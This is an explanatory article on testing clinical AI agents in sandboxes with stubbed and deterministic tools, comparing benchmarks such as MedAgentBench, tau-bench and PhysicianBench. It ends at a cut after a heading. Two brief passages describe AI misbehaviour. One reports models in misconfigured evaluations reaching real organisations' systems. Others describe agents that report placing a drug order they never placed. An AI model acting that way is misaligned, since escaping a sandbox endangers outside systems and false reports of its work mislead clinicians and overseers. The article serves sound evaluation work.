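# Testing clinical AI agents with sandboxed, deterministic tools

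## What are clinical agents, tool stubs and sandboxes?

A clinical agent is a large language model that carries out a medical or administrative task in several steps by calling software tools. A doctor might ask one to look up a patient's latest laboratory result, compare it with a threshold and order a drug if the result is too low. Hospitals keep both the result and the order in an electronic health record, the software that stores a patient's diagnoses, measurements, notes and prescriptions. An agent that can write to that record can cause a patient to receive the wrong drug. Developers therefore first test agents in a sandbox, an environment with no connection to real patients, records or networks, where stand-ins for the real tools answer the agent's requests.

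Whether a system counts as an agent depends on how it is built, not on how capable its model is. In *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) counted a system as an agent if it had at least one of four features: steps whose output shapes the next step, calls to outside tools, memory kept between steps, or several roles that divide the work. A general model that answers a medical question in a single pass does not qualify, but two chatbots that discuss a diagnosis without opening a patient record do. Sandboxes matter mainly for the narrower group of agents that call tools. In *Evaluating large language models as agents in the clinic*, Mehandru, Miao and colleagues (2024) described such agents as models with access to clinical guidelines, record databases and calculators, and argued that evaluators should examine the intermediate steps, including tool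 use, as well as the final output.

### The agent loop

A language model takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a patient's record. An ordinary program around the model does that work, and the two take turns:

1. The program gives the model an instruction, together with a description of each available tool and the arguments it needs.
2. The model produces a tool call, which is a structured request with a tool name and arguments.
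3. The program runs the tool and adds the reply to the text so far.
4. The model receives the whole lengthened text and produces the next call.
5. The loop stops when the model calls a finishing tool or the program reaches a limit on the number of steps.

An agent's tool surface is the full set of tools it may call. The agent in *MedAgentBench v2* (Chen, Postelnik and colleagues) has eleven. Six search for patients, laboratory results, vital signs, procedures, diagnoses and drug orders. Three write to the record by filing vital signs, ordering a drug, or ordering a test or other service. The last two are a calculator and a `finish` tool that submits the final answer in a fixed format. The agent has no tool for phoning the ward or asking a colleague, and its instructions forbid it to ask the user clarifying questions.

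The model receives only the text of the replies to its calls, not the record itself. The surrounding program can send a call to a hospital's server or to a few lines of test code, and if the replies match, the model's input is the same. Every stand-in described below relies on this.

### Reading and writing a health record

Record systems from different vendors store data in different ways. FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), published by the organisation HL7, is the common standard for exchanging health records between them. It divides a record into units called resources. A laboratory result is an Observation, a drug order is a MedicationRequest, and an order for a test or a referral is a ServiceRequest. Each type of resource has its own web address, and software reads and changes the record by sending ordinary web requests to these addresses.

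A GET request reads clinical data without changing it, either by fetching one resource or by searching for all resources that match a condition. A POST request normally writes data. In athenahealth's record system, according to the company's *Implementation Guide*, an application creates a new resource by sending a POST request with the content in its body. An agent would therefore use GET to look up a potassium level and POST to order potassium. PUT and PATCH requests change an existing resource.

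Software usually reads data with GET and writes it with POST, but HL7 also allows searches by POST, so a tester who counts every POST as a write will count some harmless lookups. A write can also stop an existing order instead of adding a treatment. Chen and colleagues devised a task in which the agent had to stop the older of two duplicate orders for heparin, a drug against blood clots. The agent was expected to send a MedicationRequest for heparin with the status set to cancelled or completed, but it did not identify this as the way to stop an order.

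The record state is everything stored in the test record at a given moment, including orders the agent has placed. The trajectory is the ordered sequence of the agent's messages, tool calls and tool replies in one run. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses "transcript" and "trace" as synonyms for trajectory, and defines a grader as logic that scores some aspect of the agent's performance. A grader can be a program, a model or a person, and can assess the trajectory, the record state or both. Chen and colleagues wrote a separate grading program for each type of task. These programs checked whether the agent had followed the clinical rule and whether each resource it posted had the right type, status and patient.

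### Sandboxed, deterministic and stubbed

People often use these three words as if they came as a package. They answer different questions about a test.

"Sandboxed" means isolated, so nothing the agent does can reach a real patient, record or network. A good sandbox also lets the tester reset the test record to its starting state before each run.

A tool is deterministic if the call and the current record state completely determine the reply and the next record state. In symbols, (*r*, *s′*) = *f*(*c*, *s*), where *c* is the call, *s* is the record state before it, *r* is the reply and *s′* is the record state afterwards. There is no hidden input such as a clock or a random number. The same call can still get different replies within one run if the record state changes between calls. For example, a search for potassium orders returns no results before the agent places an order and one result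 afterwards.

A tool stub returns a prepared or rule-based reply without doing what the real tool does. For example, a stubbed order tool can report that it has created an order without sending one to a pharmacy.

Each property can hold without the other two:

- An isolated copy of a hospital's complete record software, running on the real clock, is only sandboxed. It does the real work of storing and searching, and it stamps each order with the current time, so the same order gets a different reply a minute later.
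- A dose calculator in daily use on a ward is only deterministic. The same numbers always give the same dose, but nothing isolates it from patients and it does its real job.
- Suppose a hospital lets an agent read live records in a supervised trial but replaces the paging tool with code that sends no page and picks "delivered" or "no answer" at random. The paging tool is only a stub.

Mixed cases are common. The calculator of Chen and colleagues is sandboxed because it evaluates short pieces of code in a restricted environment, but it is not a stub because it does real arithmetic. It is deterministic for the sums in a dosing task. However, it also gives the agent a date-and-time library, and an expression that reads the current time, if the restrictions allow it, would make the result depend on when the code runs. Mehandru and colleagues propose simulations in which other language models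 play patients and physicians. These simulations can be fully isolated and still give a different answer each time.

The most common hidden input in testing is the clock. *Test Double Patterns* (Meszaros, 2007) gives the classic example of a test that expects a time display to read "Midnight" and fails at almost any other time of day. A clinical equivalent is the instruction to order a new HbA1C test (a measure of long-term blood sugar) if the last one is more than a year old. If the test environment used the real date, the right answer for the same patient would change once the last result was more than a year old. In the version that Chen and colleagues used, the date is always 13 November 2023.

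A FHIR server assigns an identifier to each new resource and records when the resource was last updated, so a standard server in a sandbox is not strictly deterministic until the tester fixes the clock and the identifiers. Conventional programs usually ignore these details, but a language model receives the whole reply as text, so a different identifier or timestamp changes its input.

### Stubs, spies, mocks and fakes

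Programmers replaced inconvenient components in their tests long before anyone tested language models this way. Meszaros calls such a replacement a test double, after the stunt double in films. It must accept the same calls as the real component but needs only the behaviour the test requires. His main types of test double differ in what they do with a call, and the table applies each to a drug-ordering tool.

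| Test double | What it does with a call | As a drug-order tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stub | Returns a reply that the tester set in advance | Replies "order created" and stores nothing |
| Spy | Replies like a stub and also records the call | Replies "order created" and keeps a list of orders for the grader |
| Mock | Compares the call with the calls the tester expects, and fails the test if they differ | Fails the run when an order for the wrong dose arrives |
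| Fake | Does the same job as the real component in a much simpler way | Stores the order in memory and returns it in later searches |

Meszaros further divides stubs into responders, which return valid values, and saboteurs, which return errors or unexpected values to show how the software copes.

Software testing has never had a settled vocabulary for stubs and fakes. Batchelder (2007), in *XUnit patterns*, repeats the programmer Martin Fowler's definitions, in which stubs provide "canned answers" and fakes have working implementations that take some shortcut. *Mocks, Fakes, Stubs and Dummies*, a comparison of terms by Meszaros, lists other authors who call his stub a fake, a dummy or a mock. In agent testing, "tool stub" is used just as loosely, both for what Meszaros calls a stub and for a rule-based fake that keeps a small record in memory but isn't connected to a pharmacy.

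The distinctions are still worth keeping because agents choose their own steps. One run may search for the patient first and then for the potassium level, while another may go straight to the level or look it up twice. A strict mock fails the test if calls arrive in an unexpected order, so it would reject some good runs. A fake doesn't check the order of calls, so it avoids this problem. Meszaros recommends fakes where the software and the component exchange many calls and later replies have to agree with earlier ones, which fits an agent working on a patient's record fairly well. He also warns that any test with a double runs the software in a different configuration from production, and advises keeping at least one test without the double.

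### A potassium order, right and wrong

In one task from MedAgentBench, a benchmark for agents that work in health records, the agent must check a patient's most recent potassium level. If the level is below 3.5 milliequivalents per litre (mEq/L), the agent must order 10 mEq of replacement potassium for every 0.1 mEq/L below that threshold.

This rule gives the benchmark an answer that a program can check, but it is not medical advice. *Don't stop the heart*, a preprint on language models and potassium dosing, warns that even small dosing errors can cause lethal heart rhythm disturbances, and criticises MedAgentBench for testing potassium dosing with a single rule. The preprint's clinician panel wrote a fuller set of dosing principles and 20 cases. When 54 clinicians reviewed them, they agreed strongly or somewhat with the recommended management in only 66.8% of the cases evaluated.

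The second half of the original task is a follow-up potassium test at 8 the next morning. Without it, the task needs four calls. In this example, the record of an invented patient, P1, contains one potassium result, 3.2 millimoles per litre, and no potassium order. For potassium, amounts in millimoles and milliequivalents are the same number. The tool names below follow Chen and colleagues, with simplified arguments.

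| Call | Reply | Potassium orders in the record afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `fhir_observation_search`: patient P1, serum potassium (a GET) | 3.2 mmol/L, 13 November 2023, 04:55 | None |
| `calculator`: (3.5 − 3.2) ÷ 0.1 × 10 | 30 | None |
| `fhir_medication_request_create`: patient P1, oral potassium, 30 mEq (a POST) | Created, identifier `order-1` | One, for 30 mEq |
| `finish`: "Potassium 3.2; 30 mEq ordered" | Run ends | One, for 30 mEq |

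The search tool is a stub with a prepared reply. The order tool is a small fake, since it stores what it receives, and the calculator does its real work. At the end the record contains everything it held at the start plus one new resource:

```
identifier:  order-1
type:        MedicationRequest
status:      active
intent:      order
patient:     P1
medication:  oral potassium
dose:        30 mEq
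```

Suppose the agent mistakenly orders 20 mEq. This can happen because ordinary computer arithmetic gives 0.2999999999999998 for 3.5 − 3.2, so a formula that counts only whole tenths finds two instead of three. (The calculator of Chen and colleagues also offers a library for exact decimal arithmetic, which avoids the problem.) The order tool accepts the call and returns "created", as it would for any well-formed order. The final record contains one active order for the right patient and the right drug, with 20 in the dose field. A grader that only checks whether a potassium order exists will pass this run, while one that compares the dose will fail it. The tester can then use the trajectory to trace the error to the calculator call, since the search had returned the correct level.

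In another wrong run, the agent looks up the potassium level, correctly works out a dose of 30 mEq, and calls `finish` with the message "Potassium 3.2; 30 mEq ordered" without ever calling the order tool. The message is identical to the one in the correct run, so a grader that reads nothing else will pass it. The record shows the failure because it contains no order. Anthropic's guide to agent testing, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, makes the same distinction with a flight-booking agent. The agent may end by saying that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

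Catching this failure depends on the choice of test double. If the order tool were a pure stub, which replies "created" and stores nothing, the record would look the same whether or not the agent placed the order. The tester would have to look for the missing call in the trajectory, or use a spy that keeps its own list of calls.

Both wrong runs are invented, but Chen and colleagues saw real failures of the opposite kind on this task. They describe an agent that ordered the follow-up test although the potassium level was normal, and elsewhere one that ordered replacement potassium whatever the level. They attribute the unneeded test to the task's wording, which asks the agent to "pair this order with" a morning test, and concede that a human reader could plausibly misunderstand it too. For a patient with a potassium level of 4.1, the correct run places no order and leaves the record unchanged.

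## Why test on isolated tools with fixed replies?

A developer could run the potassium task on a hospital's real record system. The agent would face real laboratory data, delays and errors, but it could also order 20 mEq instead of 30 for a patient on the ward. Isolating the tools prevents that harm, and fixing their replies makes the results much easier to interpret. A carelessly built sandbox can fail to provide either benefit.

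### What isolation and fixed replies make possible

The most obvious reason is safety. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a small error early in an agent's run can cascade into high-impact actions. In a sandbox, a mistaken drug order never reaches a pharmacy. A sandbox can still expose patients' private data if it contains copies of real records, for instance when the model runs on an outside company's servers and every tool reply is sent there as text. Using invented patients avoids this. Testers also have to check that the sandbox is isolated. In 2026, AI developers disclosed that models in misconfigured evaluations had reached the systems of real organisations.

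A sandbox can also be reset between runs, so that an order from one run does not appear in the next run's search. This works only if runs share no state. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) tested 13 models on simulated calendar, weather, medical and retail tools. Most of the tools computed their replies from the arguments alone. When Gurram replayed 10,396 stored calls to these tools, the replies matched the originals except for the current dates in weather forecasts. But calendar sessions running at the same time shared one store, so one agent could book a slot that another agent's task required to be free.

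Because testers write the test record, they can work out which order is correct before the run starts. With a live record, someone has to establish, for example, what the patient's potassium level was at the moment of the call. This advantage depends on an accurate answer key. Gurram's audit found that the stored key contradicted the request in 360 of 945 checkable tasks. One cause was a program that picked random values separately for the request and the key, so an agent could look up the requested product and still fail. Scoring with the faulty keys, instead of keys derived from the requests, cut the models' pooled accuracy from 46.8% to 27.5%.

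Fixed replies also let testers produce rare failures on demand. If a hospital server times out once in a thousand calls, a tester may wait a long time to see how the agent responds, but a stub can time out on the third call of every run. *AgentCE-Bench* (2026) instead injected faults at random, rejecting tool calls with a probability of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Random rejection gives each agent a different set of failures unless the tester fixes the random sequence in advance.

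Isolated tools with fixed replies matter because much testing involves comparing agents. Two agents tested on a live system a week apart will work with different records and perhaps different software. If the tools are deterministic and the record is reset before each run, both agents face identical conditions, although the steps they take can still differ.

Deterministic tools also let a tester change one thing and look for its effect. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) gave agents 158 multiple-choice questions to answer with PHREEQC, a deterministic simulator of water chemistry that produces very long reports. The experimenters changed only how the agent received the report, either pasted into the tool reply or as a table of contents from which it could open the lines it wanted. Afterwards they could re-run every input an agent had written and search every reply it had received.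 This let them distinguish three kinds of failure: the agent never ran the right calculation, it ran the calculation but never read the value, or it read the value but gave a different answer.

Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a synthetic sandbox to measure how agents react to changed requests, tools and replies, because real application programming interfaces (APIs, the channels through which one program calls another) add temporary faults of their own. A sandbox removes those faults, but a model can still behave differently under the same conditions, so one run before a change and one after it are weak evidence of the change's effect.

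### What the alternatives give up

| What the agent works with | What the tester gains | What the tester loses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Medical examination questions | Low cost and a fixed answer key | Evidence about searching a record or placing an order |
| Live interfaces | Real formats, delays and faults | Safe writes, resets and a stable answer key |
| Recorded replies | Real content that repeats exactly | Replies to calls nobody recorded, and the effects of the agent's own orders |
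| Replies written by a language model | A plausible reply to any call, with little programming | A dependable record state, and often the same reply twice |
| Rule-based local tools | Control over the record and every reply | Programming time, and any real behaviour the programmer did not copy |

An exam question can describe a patient with a potassium level of 3.2 and offer four doses. A model that picks 30 mEq has applied the rule correctly, but its answer doesn't show that it would place the order. The agent in the earlier example worked out the same dose and never ordered it. Such questions are still useful as a control, because if a model also gets the dose wrong there, the tools are probably not the cause of its error in the sandbox.

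### Live interfaces change, and some fail silently

ToolBench, a widely used benchmark, relied on a large collection of real APIs. According to *LiveMCPBench* (2025), the tools in such benchmarks often become unusable because their interfaces change frequently. *More Vulnerable than You Think* (2025) describes the cleaning ToolBench needed before an experiment. GPT-4o wrote trial calls for each tool, and the experimenters treated a tool as non-functional if the reply contained a message such as "404" or "unauthorized".

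In *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026) looked for faults that, unlike those above, produce no clear error. They define a silent failure as a call that appears to succeed but returns incomplete or altered information without adequately warning the agent or the user. For example, a database might return only the first 1,000 of 10,000 records, which the agent then reports as if they were the complete set.

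Their audit used ToolUniverse, a platform that connects language models to scientific databases and software. They sampled 63 of these resources at random. A language model compared each resource's documentation, website and wrapper (the code that connects its API to the agent) to find possible gaps, and generated queries to expose them. An agent ran the queries several times and the model judged the results. Two authors then checked 198 test cases across 15 resources by hand and confirmed 91 failures. Of these, 52 arose in the resource's own API and 25 in the wrapper. Missing data or fields were the most common problem. ClinVar, a public archive of genetic variants and their medical significance, marks which submissions count towards a variant's overall classification. The ToolUniverse wrapper dropped that mark, so the agent could not tell which submissions counted.

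The result of 91 out of 198 should not be read as a 46% failure rate, because the test cases came from a search for suspected gaps, and Singh and colleagues say that the proportions are not representative. They also give two accounts of how they chose the 15 resources, at random in one place and for their documented candidate failures in another. If the second account is right, the count is higher than a random choice would have given. The resources are also research databases, not hospital record systems.

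The audit shows that a live tool can reply normally but leave out something the task needs. A grader that checks only the final answer would count the resulting error against the agent. Fixed replies alone don't solve this, because a wrapper that drops a field drops it every time, and a stub copied from its output has the same gap. But a tester who wrote the test record can at least see that the field is missing.

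### Do errors in tool replies add up?

In *Grounded Scaling*, Ding and Wang (2026) argue that even occasional errors of this kind ruin long tasks. Both work at the e-commerce company Alibaba, and their main example is an agent that buys goods from suppliers. Suppose each tool reply is correct with probability δ, errors are independent, and a single wrong reply spoils the task. A task with *k* calls then succeeds with probability δ^*k*. With δ = 0.95 and ten calls, this is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60.

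In that case, a flawless agent would fail about 40% of ten-call tasks, and a tester couldn't tell it from a fallible agent on perfect tools by the score alone. But the argument is about correct replies, which Ding and Wang stress are different from consistent ones. A tool that always returns the same wrong potassium level is perfectly repeatable and has a δ of zero. So the formula supports testing on tools whose replies the tester has verified, not on tools that are merely deterministic.

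Independence is the weaker of its two main assumptions. An outage or a stale copy of the database tends to spoil many calls in one session and none in the next. With ten calls per run and a 5% error rate per call, 95% of runs succeed if all the errors fall in the same 5% of runs, but only 50% succeed if no run contains more than one error. The true chance of success can lie anywhere between 0.50 and 0.95, and shared causes push it upwards from 0.60. Ding and Wang acknowledge that clustered failures can raise the chance of success. They also claim that success still falls exponentially with the number of calls unless some share of sessions is fully reliable, which is too strong. If reliability varied evenly from 0 to 1 across sessions, the chance of success over *k* calls would fall as 1/(*k* + 1). For ten calls that is 9%, compared with 0.1% from the independent formula with the same average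 reliability.

The basic formula also assumes that the agent cannot recover from a failed call. If a failure is visible and a second attempt is independent of the first, one retry raises the chance of a correct reply from 0.95 to 0.9975, and the chance that all ten replies are correct to about 0.98. Ding and Wang argue that time, cost and rate limits restrict retries in practice. More seriously, retries do not help with silent failures, because the agent sees no reason to try again and a second call would return the same gap.

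Gurram measured something close to this in a paired experiment with seven models. The test program intercepted the agent's first tool call and replaced one argument with a wrong but valid one, such as another patient's identifier, so the agent received a well-formed reply about the wrong thing. Of 516 runs that were correct without the change, 286 (55%) went wrong with it. This figure includes models that rarely made a usable call, so there was often no argument to replace. Where the altered call ran and no other call failed, 186 of 277 previously correct runs (67%) went wrong.

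The other 91 still ended with the right call and the right answer, so "no recovery" is not a general rule, though agents failed to recover more often than a tester would like. Some of the change is ordinary variation, since 18 runs in this group went from wrong to right. The models were also old, including GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4.1-mini, and their instructions did not list the arguments each tool needed. Current agents may well recover more often.

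Ding and Wang propose an experiment to measure the effect but did not run it. A program would replace correct tool replies with plausible wrong ones, at five different rates, in τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service tasks. For tasks that need six tool calls, they predict that success will fall from 100% with no errors to 53% when one reply in ten is wrong. The 100% figure assumes an agent that makes no mistakes of its own, so a proper test would first measure each agent's success with no replies replaced, then measure the drop from that baseline.

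### Recorded and imitated replies

Recorded replies keep the content of a live system and remove the drift, but agents make calls nobody recorded. *Firefly* (2026) returns the stored reply when a call is identical to a recorded one. If the call is only similar, a language model either writes a reply based on the closest recordings or rejects the call. If nothing similar exists, the agent gets an error. Of the replies that reached the agent, 78.9% were exact copies of real ones. StableToolBench, a successor to ToolBench, takes a similar approach. As *Notation Matters* (2026) describes it, a server returns stored replies where it has them and uses a simulator based on GPT-4 for the rest.

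In *GroupTravelBench* (2026), the invented replies may have distorted the results very little. Four models planned trips with live APIs and again with recordings plus a model that invented replies. Their scores differed by at most 0.07 on the benchmark's measure of group utility and 0.55 on its other measure. The 0.55 difference is still small, though it exceeds the standard deviation between repeated runs, which was at most 0.30.

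Planning a trip mostly involves lookups, but a clinical agent also writes to the patient's chart, and a simple recording of tool replies doesn't reflect those changes. If a search for potassium orders was recorded before the agent placed one, it will still return "none" afterwards. An agent that checks its own work may then order the drug a second time.

A language model can imitate the whole tool instead. ToolEmu does this to look for risky agent behaviour, and Gurram notes that its developers checked its automatic safety evaluator against human evaluation. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) uses a model to produce realistic output from a tool's documentation alone. This is attractive for a first look at tools that have no stand-in.

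Tracking a system's stored state is much harder for a model than writing a plausible reply. In *EnvSimBench*, Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) gave seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the current state of a simulated system, a tool call and the tool's code. The models had to predict the reply and every change to the stored state, and a program checked their predictions against the result of running the code. The models predicted the state correctly 99–100% of the time when the call changed nothing, but only 10–23% of the time when it changed something. Their accuracy was 36–72% for calls that made a single change and at most 4% for calls that made five.

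A wrong final state can be hard for a tester to notice. When a case involved three or more changes and ended in the wrong state, four of the models still gave exactly the right reply 50–64% of the time. A model imitating an order tool could therefore answer "created" but lose the order, and a grader that checks the record would then fail an agent that had done everything correctly.

These numbers overstate the problem in some ways. The scoring required an exact match, and no model could predict fields such as timestamps, which depend on when the code runs. The main results also come from models with extended reasoning switched off. But the numbers may understate the problem for long runs, because Liu and colleagues supplied the correct state for every call. A simulator that has to keep track of the record itself can carry an early error into later replies.

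### Tools that follow rules

Tools written in ordinary code keep track of the changes an agent has made. *ClawsBench* (2026) replaced Gmail, Slack and three other office services with local programs, each with its own small database that the agent's calls change. Repeatable programs can still behave differently from the real services, so *ClawsBench* compared them with requests and replies recorded from real accounts. It fixed 11 recurring classes of bug and documented 65 quirks of the real services.

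Documentation alone is a poor basis for such a program. *MCP-Persona* (2026) compared stand-ins for 14 tools from Lark, a workplace application, with 50 recorded interactions, half of them failures. Before each comparison, it restored the state that the real tool had been in. Stand-ins based on the real tools' observed behaviour scored roughly three times as high on similarity to the real replies as those based only on documentation, which tended to return generic errors where the real server gave specific codes. This difference could change the result of a clinical test. An agent can correct its request if the reply names the missing dose unit. If the reply is only "invalid request", the agent has to guess, and the tester may record a failure that the hospital's own software would have helped the agent avoid.

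## How are clinical tool-use benchmarks built?

If rule-based tools keep track of an agent's changes, a tester can check the database after the agent finishes to see what it did. τ-bench, the set of simulated customer-service tasks that Ding and Wang chose for their proposed experiment, grades agents this way. Clinical benchmarks keep some parts of its design and replace others, usually because a medical record is larger than a shop's database and the right answer to a clinical task is less certain.

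### The pattern set by τ-bench

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates a shop and an airline. The shop's database contains 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders, and neither the agent nor the customer can see it directly. The agent has 15 tools, seven of which change the database. Each tool is a deterministic Python function.

A written policy sets out what the agent may do, and the tools enforce part of it. For example, the tools return an error if a payment method is not in the customer's profile. Other rules exist only in the text. The airline's free baggage allowance depends on membership level and cabin class, but the agent itself has to work out and enter the number of bags the customer must pay for.

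Another language model, a version of GPT-4, plays the customer and follows an instruction that the agent cannot read. In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If only the return or the exchange is possible, the customer prefers whichever saves more money and wants to hear both amounts. The agent must make only one change to the database, returning the bottle, and its messages must contain the figures 54.04 and 41.64.

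The score for a run is *r* = *r*_action × *r*_output, where both factors are 0 or 1. The first is 1 if the final database is identical to the correct one, and the second is 1 if the agent's messages contain every required piece of information. A single unwanted change to the database therefore makes the score 0. The number of times the agent looks up an order and the sequence in which it asks its questions don't affect the score.

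Grading an agent by the final database only works if each task has exactly one correct final state. Yao and colleagues rewrote the customer's instructions until they found no remaining ambiguity. They also ran every shop task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and checked the tasks it rarely or never solved for flaws.

They also point out that a perfect score does not guarantee a good run. An agent that processes the return without asking the customer to confirm it has broken the policy, but the database ends up the same as if it had asked. A clinical agent could likewise order a drug without checking the patient's allergies. If the patient has none, the final record is the same as if the agent had checked.

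The potassium task fits the pattern well. The patient's record is the database, the dosing rule is the policy, and for a potassium level of 3.2 the correct final record contains one new order for 30 mEq. A single correct record would be much harder to define for a patient with chest pain and four other diagnoses, because two good doctors might order different tests, and even identical orders could be worded differently in free-text fields. Clinical benchmarks therefore tend to check selected fields, accept a range of doses or ask a language model to judge.

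### What MedAgentBench contains

The potassium task comes from *MedAgentBench* (Jiang, Black and colleagues, 2025). Two internal medicine physicians wrote the benchmark's 300 tasks, which fall into ten categories. Half of the tasks only require the agent to retrieve information, such as a patient's record number, the latest magnesium level or the average blood glucose over 24 hours. The other half require it to change the record by documenting a blood pressure, ordering a test, referring the patient to a surgeon or prescribing a drug.

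Each task has an instruction like one a clinician would type, and usually a context like one a hospital's system administrators would supply. For the potassium task, the context gives the current time, the codes for the test and the drug, and the dosing rule. The agent doesn't have to know how much potassium to give, so a good score is evidence that it can find a value and apply a rule, but little evidence of its medical knowledge.

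The 100 patients come from a de-identified research database at Stanford. Jiang and colleagues sampled them at random from people with an inpatient sodium test ordered on the morning of 13 November 2023, and the benchmark treats 10:15 that day as the current time. They replaced names, addresses, phone numbers and record numbers with invented ones. The patients have 785,207 records: 563,426 laboratory results and vital signs, 124,969 procedures, 74,821 diagnoses and 21,991 drug orders. That is almost 8,000 per patient, so an agent has to search for what it needs. The data include no clinical notes and no drugs prescribed "as needed".

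The agent has nine functions, which cover the same six kinds of search and three kinds of write as the *MedAgentBench v2* tools described earlier, but not the calculator. In each round the agent must reply with only a GET request, a POST request or a final answer. It fails if it produces anything else or needs more than eight rounds.

### Orders that go nowhere

A GET request goes to a real FHIR server running the open-source program HAPI FHIR, and the agent receives the raw reply. A POST request never reaches the server. The harness, which is the program that runs the test, only checks that the order is valid JSON, the data format the agent uses for orders. It then sends the agent a success message and stores nothing in the patient's record.

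Jiang and colleagues kept orders from reaching the server because storing them would have meant restarting it between tasks. The server takes about 90 seconds to start, so for the 150 tasks that involve a write, the restarts alone would take 3.75 hours per model if the tasks ran one after another. Without stored orders, one running server can handle every task and every model, and a search returns the same results however many agents have used the server before.

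The three functions that write are spies in Meszaros's terms, because the saved conversation preserves each call for the grader. The grader compares the agent's answer with one from a reference solution for retrieval tasks, and applies handwritten rules to the content of the POST requests for action tasks. These checks are enough to catch both of the wrong potassium runs described earlier.

The grader cannot check whether a hospital's server would have accepted the order, and real servers reject some orders that parse. If a careful agent searches for its new order, it gets the old list, which is the problem described earlier for recorded replies. It may then place the order again or use up its remaining rounds looking for it. In a real record system, searching for the order after placing it would be a useful safeguard.

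Treating a sent order as a stored one makes little difference when the task ends with that order, and about 70% of MedAgentBench's tasks take only one or two steps. It matters more when a later step depends on an earlier write, such as when the agent has to correct an order it has just placed.

### The first scores and the later 91%

Of the 12 models that Jiang and colleagues tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 had the best overall success rate, 69.67%. It solved 85.33% of the retrieval tasks but only 54.00% of the action tasks. It solved every one-step task, 82% of the two-step tasks and 23% of the longer ones. Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 71.33% of the action tasks, the most of any model, but only 52.67% of the retrieval tasks.

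Jiang and colleagues suggest that hospitals could start with uses that only retrieve information, since most models did better on those tasks, though three of the 12 did better on actions. The scoring of retrieval tasks was strict about format, so an agent that answered "The last HbA1C value is 5.4%" failed if the correct answer was listed as the bare number. Gemini 2.0 Flash produced invalid actions in 54% of cases, often because it wrapped its request in code markers. Some of the gap between models, and between the two kinds of task, may reflect how well models followed format instructions.

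In *MedAgentBench v2*, Chen, Postelnik and colleagues later raised the score from 69.67% to 91% with a revised agent scaffold, meaning the program, tools and instructions around the model. Their calculator and `finish` tool handle two jobs that the original agent had to do unaided, so the rise cannot be credited to better models alone.

### Five other designs

Later benchmarks changed almost every part of this design. In *AgentClinic*, Schmidgall, Ziaei and colleagues (2026) test whether a "doctor" model can diagnose a patient through conversation. Other language models play the patient, supply the test results and decide whether the diagnosis is correct.

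Two benchmarks focus on reading records. *FHIR-AgentBench* (Lee, Bach and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,931 questions, each about a single patient's FHIR record. *From Conversation to Query Execution* (Lee, Chay and colleagues, 2025) introduces EHR-ChatQA, where a simulated user starts with a vague question. The agent has to find out what the user means and then write a query in SQL, the standard database language.

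The other two benchmarks involve long tasks with many writes. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) adapts 100 tasks from real consultations between primary care doctors and specialists. The tasks take 27 tool calls on average. *χ-Bench* (Chen, Metelski and colleagues, 2026) simulates the administrative side of American healthcare. In its tasks, a clinic asks an insurer to approve a treatment, the insurer reviews the request, or a nurse contacts a patient and writes a care plan.

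| Benchmark | Patient data | Tools | Are writes executed? | Random parts besides the agent | Grading | Best score, model and year of report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MedAgentBench | 100 de-identified Stanford patients | 9 | No, only parsed | None | Program | 69.67%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, 2025; later 91% with a revised scaffold |
| AgentClinic | Exam questions, hospital records, journal cases | 6 optional aids; tests requested in conversation | No shared record to write to | Patient, test results, grader | Language model | 62.1% on exam cases, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2026 |
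| FHIR-AgentBench | De-identified records from a public database | 3 components, in different combinations | Tasks only read | Grader | Language model | 50%, o4-mini, 2025 |
| EHR-ChatQA | De-identified records from two public databases | 6 | Tasks only read | Simulated user, web search | Program | 81.3% and 35.8% on its two task types, o4-mini, 2025 |
| PhysicianBench | De-identified and altered Stanford records | 14 | Yes, on a FHIR server | Model-based graders | Programs, language model, or both | 46.3%, GPT-5.5, 2026 |
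| χ-Bench | 50 simulated patients | 87 | Yes, in a simulator | At least the model-based grader | Program and language model must both pass the run | 28.0%, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, 2026 |

### What stored writes add

In PhysicianBench, the agent has nine search tools, four tools that create drug orders, service requests, appointments and messages, and one that writes files. The server stores whatever the agent creates. Each task runs in its own container, a self-contained copy of the server with the patient's record already loaded, and the harness deletes the container afterwards. Liu and colleagues thus accept the overhead of a fresh server for every task, which Jiang and colleagues avoided.

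In a test with a server that stores orders, an agent that looks up the order it placed will find it. After the run, a grading program queries the server for the expected order and checks its type, status, codes and dose. The program ignores anything dated before the task began, so that it doesn't count orders already in the record as the agent's. If the order is there, a tester can conclude that this particular server accepted and kept it, which can't be established by parsing the agent's request alone.

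A grader can detect some errors without stored writes. In the two models that Liu and colleagues examined closely, the most common failure in executing actions was that the agent described the right action in its notes but never created the order. MedAgentBench's grader would also detect this failure, since the POST request would be missing from the conversation.

A more important difference is that one write can trigger others. When an agent in χ-Bench submits a request to the insurer, the simulator creates a matching case on the insurer's side and may assign a reviewer or send a letter. A case can have any of 29 statuses, with rules for moving between them, and an agent cannot edit a step after handing the case on. A missing document can therefore cause problems in every later step, as it would in a real office. A harness that only returns "success" cannot reproduce this. However, the results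 are harder to interpret, because a failure in the last stage may have begun several stages earlier.

Grading also depends on how much of the stored record the grader checks. τ-bench compares the whole database, so it detects an order that nobody asked for. A program that checks only for a statin at the right dose will miss an unnecessary second drug. But a strict comparison of whole records would fail an agent for ordering a sensible extra blood test. Liu and colleagues partly cover this gap with rubrics, written lists of criteria that tell a grading model to check the agent's notes for unsafe recommendations.

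### Real records, invented cases and the answer key

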